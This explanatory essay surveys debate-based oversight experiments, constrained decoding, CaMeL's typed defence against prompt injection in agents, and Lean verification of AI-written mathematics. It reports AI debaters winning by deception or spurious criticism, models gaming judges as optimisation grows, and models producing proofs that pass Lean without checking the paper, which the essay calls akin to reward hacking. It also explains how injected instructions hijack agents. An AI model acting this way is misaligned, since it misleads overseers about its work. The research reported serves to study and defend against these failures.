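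Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a hidden text, and it mostly failed. They had GPT-4 argue both sides of questions from ten standard benchmarks before a GPT-4 judge. Debate did worse than the best single-model method on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. On very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to make a persuasive case. On general knowledge questions, Claude 2, a weaker judge, did no better with GPT-4 debaters than it did alone. Models also tended to give up when assigned a wrong answer they could not plausibly defend, whereas a long story usually contains something either side can quote.

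In reply, the researchers concede that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. They expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also think that better models, or models trained to debate, might succeed where theirs failed.

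This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it makes success depend on the checker, and many subjects have no equivalent of a string search. A simulation, for instance, can show what happens in the cases someone runs, but it usually can't show that a general argument is valid. Results from debate experiments up to 2024 were also mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that early debates between humans on QuALITY questions did not significantly help the judges, but later ones between skilled humans did. It also reports that results without hidden information were less consistent than those of Khan and colleagues.

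### Debates since 2025

Newer experiments have mostly dropped the quotation check, and several have also dropped the hidden text. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, kept the QuALITY stories and the judge who cannot read them, but describe no check on quotations. They ran tournaments between different instructions for debaters, discarded the losers and had a model write variations on the winners for the next generation. Instructions that won more debates generally led to more accurate judges. In one run with a small model, though, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. Nobody has tested whether a quotation check would have prevented that.

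*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) replaces the string search with a model. One debater breaks a claim about a QuALITY story into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The process repeats on one of the smaller claims until a claim is simple enough to check. A larger model then decides whether that claim is true, by majority vote over several attempts. Unlike a string search, this can test a paraphrase or an inference, but it requires trusting a fallible model again. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning, but the debaters had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

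Better models have made debate work on some tasks without hidden text or quotations. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding, logic or mathematics problem and another criticise it. The critic could agree if it found no fault. Judges made better decisions with debate than with consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. On logic puzzles, debate raised accuracy by about 11 points for both the Gemini and the Claude Opus judges. Debate helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong solutions that judges accepted.

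The weakest judges summarised the arguments without checking them, and better judges still relied heavily on the critic. One Qwen judge scored 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. The questions that mislead critics are probably harder, which may explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, although they had been instructed to verify the solution themselves. Judges who ignore the marks on unverified quotations show much the same weakness.

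Debates about science give mixed results too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, with 507 human participants. The debates did not require checked quotations. Humans corrected their views after reading debates. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

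The research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether debate still helps once a model optimises against the judge. It generated many solutions to ten programming problems and selected the ones a weaker judge preferred. As the selection became stricter, the judge approved more solutions but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critic's best arguments as well made no clear difference.

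Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in full training at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge was given only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and peak accuracy was slightly higher (74.7%, against 72.6% without one). Training on the known correct answers gave 77.3%.

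This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and the judge sided with it on almost every problem, whether the critic was right or wrong. Limiting the critic to at most 150 words stopped this, but it sometimes cut off a useful explanation. Khan and colleagues had set the same maximum for their debaters because their model judges also favoured longer arguments. So even without the quotation check, a rule that a simple program can enforce was still necessary, although it tests only length.

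A different quotation rule could require a critic to quote the exact line of a solution that it considers wrong. A program could then confirm that the line is there, and the judge could concentrate on it. This would stop a critic from attacking something the solution does not contain, but the critic could still quote a correct line and call it a mistake. Kenton and colleagues report that critics in another group's experiment learned to win with spurious criticism. It may also be some time before such a rule is used in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods of scalable oversight (the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors) in production.

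## Answers forced into a fixed format

A limit on the length of a criticism is a very simple format rule. Commercial software relies on much more detailed ones, because a model's output often goes straight into another program. An insurer's payment system, for example, may need each decision on a claim as one word from a short list, and a paragraph would stop it working. Constrained decoding blocks invalid tokens as the model writes, so the developer doesn't have to reject such answers and ask again.

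### How the blocking works

The developer first describes the format in a schema, usually written in JSON Schema. This language describes data in JSON, a common text format made up of named fields and their values. The insurer's schema might require one field called "decision", whose value is "approve", "refuse" or "unsure".

Software then turns the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with arrows between them. Each arrow carries a piece of text, and every route from the start to a final state spells out a valid answer. Before each new token, the software finds the state the text has reached and works out which tokens can still lead to a final state. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

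An automaton with a fixed number of states cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth. The system described in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) therefore uses a grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. Preparing the grammar for a typical new schema takes under ten seconds, and later requests reuse it. Some constraints need more than a grammar. Banning repeated items in a list, for instance, requires the software to store every earlier item. No tool yet enforced such constraints during generation, according to an article by the software company .txt that the JSON Schema project published in 2025.

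To write the rescaling as a formula, let p(t) be the probability that the model gives to token t after the text so far, and let S be the sum of p over all the allowed tokens. Constrained decoding replaces p with q:

q(t) = p(t) / S if t is allowed, and q(t) = 0 if it is not

Suppose a model has read a doubtful insurance claim and each of the three words is a single token. The model gives the three words a total probability of 0.40, and the other 0.60 goes to tokens that would start an ordinary sentence. With S = 0.40, each word's probability rises by a factor of 2.5. The last column shows the result if the developer leaves "unsure" out of the schema.

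| Next token | Model's own probability | Three words allowed | "unsure" left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| refuse | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| unsure | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0 |
| anything else | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

### When the format leaves no way out

With all three words available, the most likely answer is "unsure". Without that option, S falls to 0.16 and the most likely answer is "approve", which the model originally gave a probability of only 10%. The output is valid in both cases. The payment system receives only the word "approve", which doesn't show that 84% of the model's probability was on something outside the schema.

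BoundaryML's *Structured outputs create false confidence* makes the same point with a photograph of an elephant and a schema for receipts. A model that can write freely could reply that the picture shows no receipt, but a model confined to the schema has to fill in the fields.

A fixed format can easily include an option for missing or uncertain answers. OpenAI's example schema for extracting tasks from meeting notes lets the due date be empty if the notes don't give one. OpenAI also reports safety refusals through a separate channel, so the model doesn't have to put them in the developer's fields. But adding "unsure" only helps if the model gives it a high probability when the evidence is weak. A model that wrongly but confidently favors "approve" will choose it whether or not "unsure" is available.

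### How often the format holds

OpenAI tested its system on complicated schemas in 2024. An older GPT-4 model matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A newer model trained to follow schemas reached 93%, and blocking invalid tokens raised this to 100%. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, still lists exceptions to the guarantee that outputs will match the schema: the model may refuse the request or reach the length limit before completing the answer. The system also accepts only part of the JSON Schema language.

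That last restriction matters a lot in practice. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six constrained decoding tools. The table gives results for 1,707 schemas for function calls (requests for another program to do something) and 1,240 large schemas from GitHub, each with 100 to 500 fields. The last column counts only the large schemas that the tool accepted.

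| Tool | Valid output, function calls | Valid output, large schemas | Valid output, large schemas the tool accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's tool ran with a different model from the others, so its first two figures are not directly comparable with theirs. It rejected most large schemas, but its output matched every schema it accepted. Outlines did badly mainly because it exceeded the test's time limits, which were 40 seconds to prepare a schema and 40 more to write the answer. These results are from early 2025, and the tools have probably improved since.

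Geng and colleagues also ran the tools on the official test suite for JSON Schema, which covers 45 categories of features. They call a tool under-constrained if it allows an output that breaks the schema, and over-constrained if it blocks a valid one. XGrammar was under-constrained on at least one test in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one.

A developer can protect against unsound blocking by running a format checker on the finished answer. UK AISI's *Structured Output*, part of the documentation for the institute's model-testing software, tells users to do this because some models ignore the strict setting. The check also reduces the amount of code the developer has to trust, because the checker only has to read a complete text, while the blocking software has to predict which unfinished texts can still become valid.

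Even blocking every output that breaks the format doesn't ensure that the values are correct. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for orders that arrived late. The schema limits the model to real column names and six comparison signs, and the correct query selects orders whose delivery date is later than the expected date. If the model writes "less than" instead of "greater than", the query is still valid, but it returns the orders that arrived early.

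With blocking, both right and wrong answers pass the format check, so the share of accepted answers that are right is p, the model's own success rate. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether blocking lowers p.

### Whether formats harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and two similar formats on several small models. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B got 75% right in free text and 49% when the instructions specified a JSON schema. On tasks that involved choosing from a list, such as picking a diagnosis, models often did as well or better in JSON.

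Some of the losses had simple causes. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several names using OpenAI's older JSON mode, it put the answer before the reasoning every time, so the reasoning could not help. On the mathematics problems, 23% of Llama's JSON answers contained format errors, which may explain part of its drop. Tam and colleagues argue that format errors cannot be the main cause, because Llama made almost none on the last-letter task and still lost 38 points.

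Kurt disputed these results in *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 article on the blog of .txt, the company that makes Outlines. Kurt pointed out that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the format with an example and put the reasoning first, then ran Llama 3 8B with and without blocking. Accuracy rose slightly with blocking on all three reasoning tasks, from 77% to 78%, 73% to 77% and 41% to 44%. Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts with a slightly newer Llama model and found gains of up to four points.

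Kurt's company sells this technology, but the criticism of the prompt is fair. The two sides also measured partly different things. Kurt kept the prompt the same and switched the blocking on and off, whereas Tam and colleagues compared free text with the combination of instructions and format. Both could be right if most of the harm comes from asking for a format and little from enforcing it.

### How blocking distorts the probabilities

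In theory, blocking tokens can itself change which answer is most likely. Suppose that "approve" is two tokens, "app" and "rove", while "refuse" and "unsure" are one token each. The model gives "app" a probability of 0.30, "refuse" 0.06 and "unsure" 0.24. Only a third of the probability of "app" is for "approve", and the rest is for "apparently". The software allows "app" because it can lead to a valid answer, but then allows only "rove" after it. The allowed first tokens add up to 0.60, so "approve" ends up with 0.50, "refuse" with 0.10 and "unsure" with 0.40. The most likely answer has changed from "unsure" to "approve" because the probability of "apparently" was counted toward "approve".

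Blocking invalid tokens generally preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but it can change the relative probabilities of whole answers. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an extreme example with strings of five binary digits. The rule allows any string that starts with 1, but a string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so a model that assigns every string equal probability should produce 00000 one time in 17. With blocking, it produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and every later digit must then be 0.

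Researchers want whole answers to keep their relative probabilities. *AdapTrack* (2025) states that if the model gives one valid answer three times the probability of another, the constrained system should too. One way to achieve this is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid answer. With the insurer's three words this takes 2.5 attempts on average, but for a long schema it could take thousands. To get the same result in one attempt, the software would have to calculate the total probability of all valid endings at each step, which usually takes too much computation.

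The distortion can build up over a long answer. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that it becomes large when the model assigns little probability to the allowed tokens at many steps. The paper proposes that the model first write a draft without format constraints, which makes the right formatted tokens more likely. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with disallowed tokens blocked and rewards it for the quality of the complete answer.

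### What the experiments of 2026 found

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two possible causes separately. They gave six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6. Distortion therefore had a real but minor effect on these models, and better blocking algorithms could recover only a small part of the lost accuracy.

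Letting the model answer in free text and then convert its answer in a second request significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lowered it in two. Hidden reasoning before the visible answer also recovered most of the loss on these problems, but it didn't help with writing tasks. Newer commercial models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost almost no accuracy even without these methods.

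GPT-5.4 nano was an exception. It did well in JSON, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the software enforced a grammar for XML, another data format. The model began filling the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. These answers satisfied the grammar, so a developer who watched only the validity rate would have missed the problem.

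Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger effect for Claude Haiku 4.5. On hard competition problems, its accuracy fell from 89% in free text to 53% in JSON, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89%. The two studies' results for Haiku probably differ because Fan's schema was far more demanding. It required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, while Lee and colleagues' schema required only reasoning and an answer. Many of Haiku's JSON answers also reached the length limit. When Fan asked for the same details in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 81%, so the format accounts for most of the loss and the extra detail for some of it.

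Fan argues that reasoning and formatting compete when a problem is near the limit of what a model can do. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when it had to answer through a function call, because it skipped the written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96% to 91% on harder competition problems, a difference of only seven answers out of 133. Fan also cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

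The practical advice is much less disputed than the theory. The model should reason first and then produce the formatted answer. If the schema has a reasoning field, that field should come before the answer. Current leading models usually reason at length before they reply, so a fixed format probably makes their answers only slightly worse on most tasks.

### Type-safe code, legal moves and sound steps

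The same method can enforce rules about meaning. In many programming languages, each value has a type, such as number or text, and the language forbids operations that mix types wrongly. Mündler and colleagues extended constrained decoding to these rules in 2025, so that a model can write only type-safe code (Ma and Hu, *Logically Constrained Decoding*, 2025).

Enforcing types is harder than matching brackets. Suppose a function must return text and the model has written "return n", where n is a number. The line is wrong if it ends there, but it could continue as "return n.toString()", which converts the number to text. So the software has to work out whether any continuation would have the right type. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that blocking invalid continuations helps small models more than large ones when the rules suit the code the task requires.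 Type-safe code can still be wrong, for example if a function adds a discount to a price when it should subtract it.

Ma and Hu replaced the automaton with a program that implements the rules of chess. It tracks the board, lists the legal moves and blocks any token that cannot be part of one. Nine open-weight models each played 20 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of five difficulty levels, first without blocking and then with it.

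| How the game ended | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Model tried an illegal move | 897 | 0 |
| Model lost by checkmate | 3 | 898 |
| Draw | 0 | 2 |

When illegal chess moves weren't blocked, the models made about five legal moves on average before an illegal one. With blocking, they followed the rules perfectly but won none of their 900 games. The models were small and could not reason in writing before a move, so they probably played below their best. But the rules of chess only determine which moves are allowed, so even a player who picks legal moves at random follows them perfectly.

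Proofs gave a very different result. Ma and Hu used resolution, a proof method with a single rule: from "A or x" and "B or not x", it follows that "A or B", since x is either true or false. The models had to prove that three pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only two holes, by assuming that they can and deriving a contradiction. When the software blocked unsound steps, every model completed the proof every time. Without blocking, no model completed it in 50 attempts.

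A useless step in a resolution proof only wastes time, because everything proved earlier remains available, whereas a bad chess move can lose the game. There are finitely many statements to derive, so a model that keeps making new sound steps must eventually reach the contradiction. Poor choices still make the proof longer. With four pigeons and three holes, one small model's proofs ranged from 126 to 627 statements, and Ma and Hu had to block needlessly long statements to make the task manageable. In most of mathematics the number of possible steps has no limit, so soundness alone would not get a model to the end of a proof. Proof assistants such as Lean can express whole theorems as types, but someone still has to find a proof.

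### Types as a barrier in agents

Types can also limit the damage that untrusted text does to an AI agent, a system in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar. An outsider may place text that looks like an instruction in a web page or message that the agent reads. If the model obeys it, the outsider controls the agent's tools. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make the agent do a different task from attacks that keep the task the same but give the agent false information.

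CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request but never the untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and makes no decisions. It can only return values of the types the program specifies. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.

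Suppose a user asks the agent to find the date of the next residents' meeting in their email and add it to their calendar. The planner writes a program that fetches the relevant messages, uses the quarantined model to extract a date, and creates a calendar entry. A message containing an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox doesn't change the plan, because the planner never reads it. The instruction may well mislead the quarantined model, but the program accepts only a date from that model, so its output can't add a step to the plan.

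An attacker can pass very little through a narrow type such as a date, but a free-text field can carry a whole message. CaMeL therefore also tracks where values come from. Before each tool call, its interpreter checks the origin of the data against a security policy, which might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from an untrusted email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which limits what the agent's software as a whole can reach. If the sandbox permits email, a deceived agent can still send private data in a message that looks normal.

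The protection against added steps depends on the trusted base, which includes the interpreter, the record of origins and the policy, and not on either model's ability to recognise an attack. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises this choice because features that remain, such as error handling, make it hard to prove where information can flow. It suggests building the record of origins into the language's types so that software could check a program before it runs.

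A barrier also has to stop whatever fails its check. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a system for agents that checks the type and content of each output and sends any errors back to the model for another try. If the last try fails too, developers can let the system pass on the original output unchecked so that it keeps running. That may be sensible for an assistant that drafts summaries, but it would defeat the purpose of CaMeL, because an attacker could get past the barrier just by making the check fail.

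Because CaMeL is strict, an agent using it will complete fewer tasks than an unprotected one. If the user says "do what the instructions in this document tell you", the planner cannot write the steps without reading the document, and letting it read the document would remove the protection. The planner must also write code for data it has not seen, so an unexpected layout can break the program. The policy will sometimes block a legitimate action, such as sending a file to a colleague's new address that appears only in an email. The user then has to approve the action by hand, and people who approve many requests may stop reading them.

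The second kind of attack, which supplies false information, can still succeed. If an outsider sends a message with the wrong date for the residents' meeting, the quarantined model can extract that date accurately from the message, the date passes the type check and the user misses the meeting. An honest mistake in a genuine email would have the same effect. The record of origins can help, since the calendar entry could show who sent the date, and the user may know whether that person organises the meetings.

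## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics papers and the Lean code that came with them

A type in Lean can be far stricter than one that accepts any date. If the type states a theorem, its only values are proofs of that theorem, so a plausible guess won't be accepted. AI models can write long proofs that look convincing but are wrong. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that forcing their output into a formally verified language would in principle solve most of this problem. In 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of research papers by its models and attached Lean code to many of them.

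### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 4 :=
  by decide
```

The first line names the theorem and states it. The second line gives a command that makes Lean produce a proof. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that Lean turns this command into a very short formal proof, which the kernel checks mainly by evaluating the claim and getting "true". If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the result would be "false" and Lean would report an error. Most theorems need more than a calculation, so a person or a model writes out the steps or uses commands that search for them, and the kernel checks the resulting formal proof.

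Mathematicians who write Lean usually import Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems that human experts have checked. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this library as the main reason for choosing Lean. A new proof can use any theorem in it, and the meaning of a new statement depends on the library's definitions.

In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. These gaps are easy to detect because a single command lists everything a theorem assumes, including any use of "sorry".

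The kernel is a small program, but the proofs it checks can be very large. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

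### A false statement that compiles

Buzzard also shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line Lean version makes this claim for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. It compiles, which means that Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

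Someone would soon notice this mistake, because the kernel would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero but writes "a < 0" instead of "a > 0". No natural number is below 0, so the theorem now applies to no number, and a proof of a line or two will pass. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that the formal statement is true, but it doesn't show that the statement is as strong as its author intended.

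### The August and October releases

OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, according to which certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments, using about $2,000 of computation at the company's prices. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean.

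A much larger release followed on October 6, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had been given about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and says the model solved special cases of another 27%.

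If the 234 full solutions are right, a checker that accepted them along with wrong solutions to 2% of the other problems would accept about 75 wrong papers. These would make up almost a quarter of all the papers it accepted.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel is very good at catching this kind of mistake, because it rejects any step that depends on the wrong sign.

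About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, but that code did not always prove what the paper did. Buzzard finds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an inequality about rings that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result in itself, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily think that the kernel had checked the conjecture.

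OpenAI described the Lean code as formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished on the day of release. Unfinished formalisations also help explain why published counts differ. Leech and colleagues count only complete Lean certificates and find them for 42% of the problems, while Buzzard's 45% includes papers with any Lean code.

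A Lean expert can usually spot such a mismatch by comparing the main formal theorem with the paper. In November, nobody had done this systematically for the whole release. Buzzard saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues had already noted in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the papers differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways.

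### How much a reader has to check

A formal statement is easier to check when Mathlib already defines its terms. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes only nine lines because Mathlib defines the zeta function. Leech and colleagues conclude that the statement would be hard to rig.

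Other statements need thousands of lines of new definitions:

| Formal statement | New code that determines its meaning |
|---|---|
| Zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | 9 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | over 10,000 lines |

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. These are several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. In 2026 the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library in which, according to the Lean website, humans set the direction and AI contributors write and review the code. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip most of those lines, but still has to read the roughly 5,600 that contain the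 definitions. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them carefully.

Buzzard considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the kernel would reject every proof. But the kernel would still accept a proof if a definition covered too many groups. If every simple group met the definition of a sporadic group, for example, the theorem would be trivial. The Lean version of the Hodge conjecture lacks even this partial protection, because it is a statement without a proof.

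AI review of the definitions is not yet reliable. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI models doing most of the accuracy checking. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users' responses, including one from a user who looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, and could not find a single one without a fatal error. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that the largest AI-written formalisations are now too big for any one person to read and check without substantial help.

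A program cannot fully confirm that a formal statement S matches an informal question Q, as *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues. The program can compare S only with another formal object, so someone must first translate Q into a second formal statement, and that translation then needs checking too. At some point a person has to judge, without a formal check, that a formal statement means what it should.

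But mathematicians can make that judgement in advance, by agreeing on a formal statement before the model tries to prove it. The model then cannot substitute an easier one, as with Necula's proof-carrying code. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as it was already stated in Mathlib. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that two independent tools compared the proved theorem with the library's version. The Lean and Mathlib organisations certified both the statement and the proof within a day, although the archive had more than 17 million lines.

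### When Lean proves the theorem but not the paper

Even a perfectly matched statement leaves a further question. Lean can show that a theorem is true while the proof in the accompanying paper is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a school-level example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof says that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative. Both claims are false. At x = 0, for instance, p is 1 but the proposed product is −1, because x − 1 is negative there.

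They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to turn this argument into a Lean proof. The model instead returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows. Lean accepted the new proof, and anyone who took this as a check on the original argument would wrongly conclude that the original was sound.

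The same thing can happen with a correct argument. In another test, the researchers supplied a proof that starts by changing to a more convenient coordinate system. The model skipped that step and wrote a more direct proof. Both proofs were valid, but Lean checked only the model's.

Bastounis and colleagues then looked at a much harder case, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. These equations describe how fluids move, and whether their solutions always stay smooth was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code, and the researchers found places where the two differ.

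One is a lemma about a function F and the solution of an equation involving F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. The difference comes from a sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid. In the paper, the term for a point at distance r shrinks roughly as 1/r³. The number of points at about that distance grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about 1/r², and the total is finite. The Lean proof makes the terms shrink as 1/r⁴, which also gives a finite total but requires one more derivative of F.

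The paper and the Lean code also differ in how they bound the effect of pressure in a proof that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space, and it comes from a different chain of inequalities. The two bounds are hard to compare, so the Lean result does not confirm the paper's.

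None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because the kernel checked the proof with the changed steps in it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They warn only that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. This matters to anyone who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas elsewhere, since the kernel may have checked a weaker version of it or not checked it at all.

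These differences are likely because a model revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel has no access to the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, a faithful translation of it will fail, so the model has to find another way to prove the result. This helps a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but for one who wants to check the paper, it is much like reward hacking, because the code passes the check without confirming the paper's argument.

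A model could instead write the paper from the finished Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues reply that someone would still have to check that the new prose matches the code. That is true, but they don't discuss an advantage of this approach. An error in the prose would be a mistake in describing a valid proof, and a reader who suspected one could look up the corresponding step in the code.

### Whether a program could always translate faithfully

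Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses a textbook passage that seems trivial. The book lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ), where k is at least 9. It defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

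The algebra is obvious, but the passage makes sense only if N exists. With the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, where k = 2, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no n without a solution and N does not exist. A careless Lean translation still passes, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, which makes N = 0 and r = 1. Lean then proves the identity, which is just 4 = 4 here, for a number that the book never successfully defined.

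A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate the passage. The researchers prove that no program can make the right decision for every polynomial on the list, even with access to a perfect solver for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Such a solver could tell the translator whether the equation has a solution for any particular n. The translator could then try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find N if it existed, but otherwise the search would never end. The proof shows that no other method avoids this in every case.

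More complicated definitions make the problem even harder. The researchers construct a passage at each level of difficulty in a standard ranking of unsolvable problems. They therefore call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a finite level of the ranking.

The result assumes that the translator must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a statement that none exists, and must always be right. It doesn't cover a translator that may say "I don't know". The proof also depends on families of artificial definitions, whereas in ordinary papers mathematicians usually show that the objects they define exist. A translator could also state the missing assumption and prove that the identity holds if N exists, although this is a weaker claim than the one in the book. The theorem rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't establish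 how often a good one would fail on real papers. The failures in OpenAI's and Meta's code are better evidence on that question, and they have more ordinary causes.

### Whether a proof nobody understands is useful

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process. They read a proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use its ideas elsewhere. The three argued that formal verifications of computer programs would never go through this process because these were too long and dull for anyone to read.

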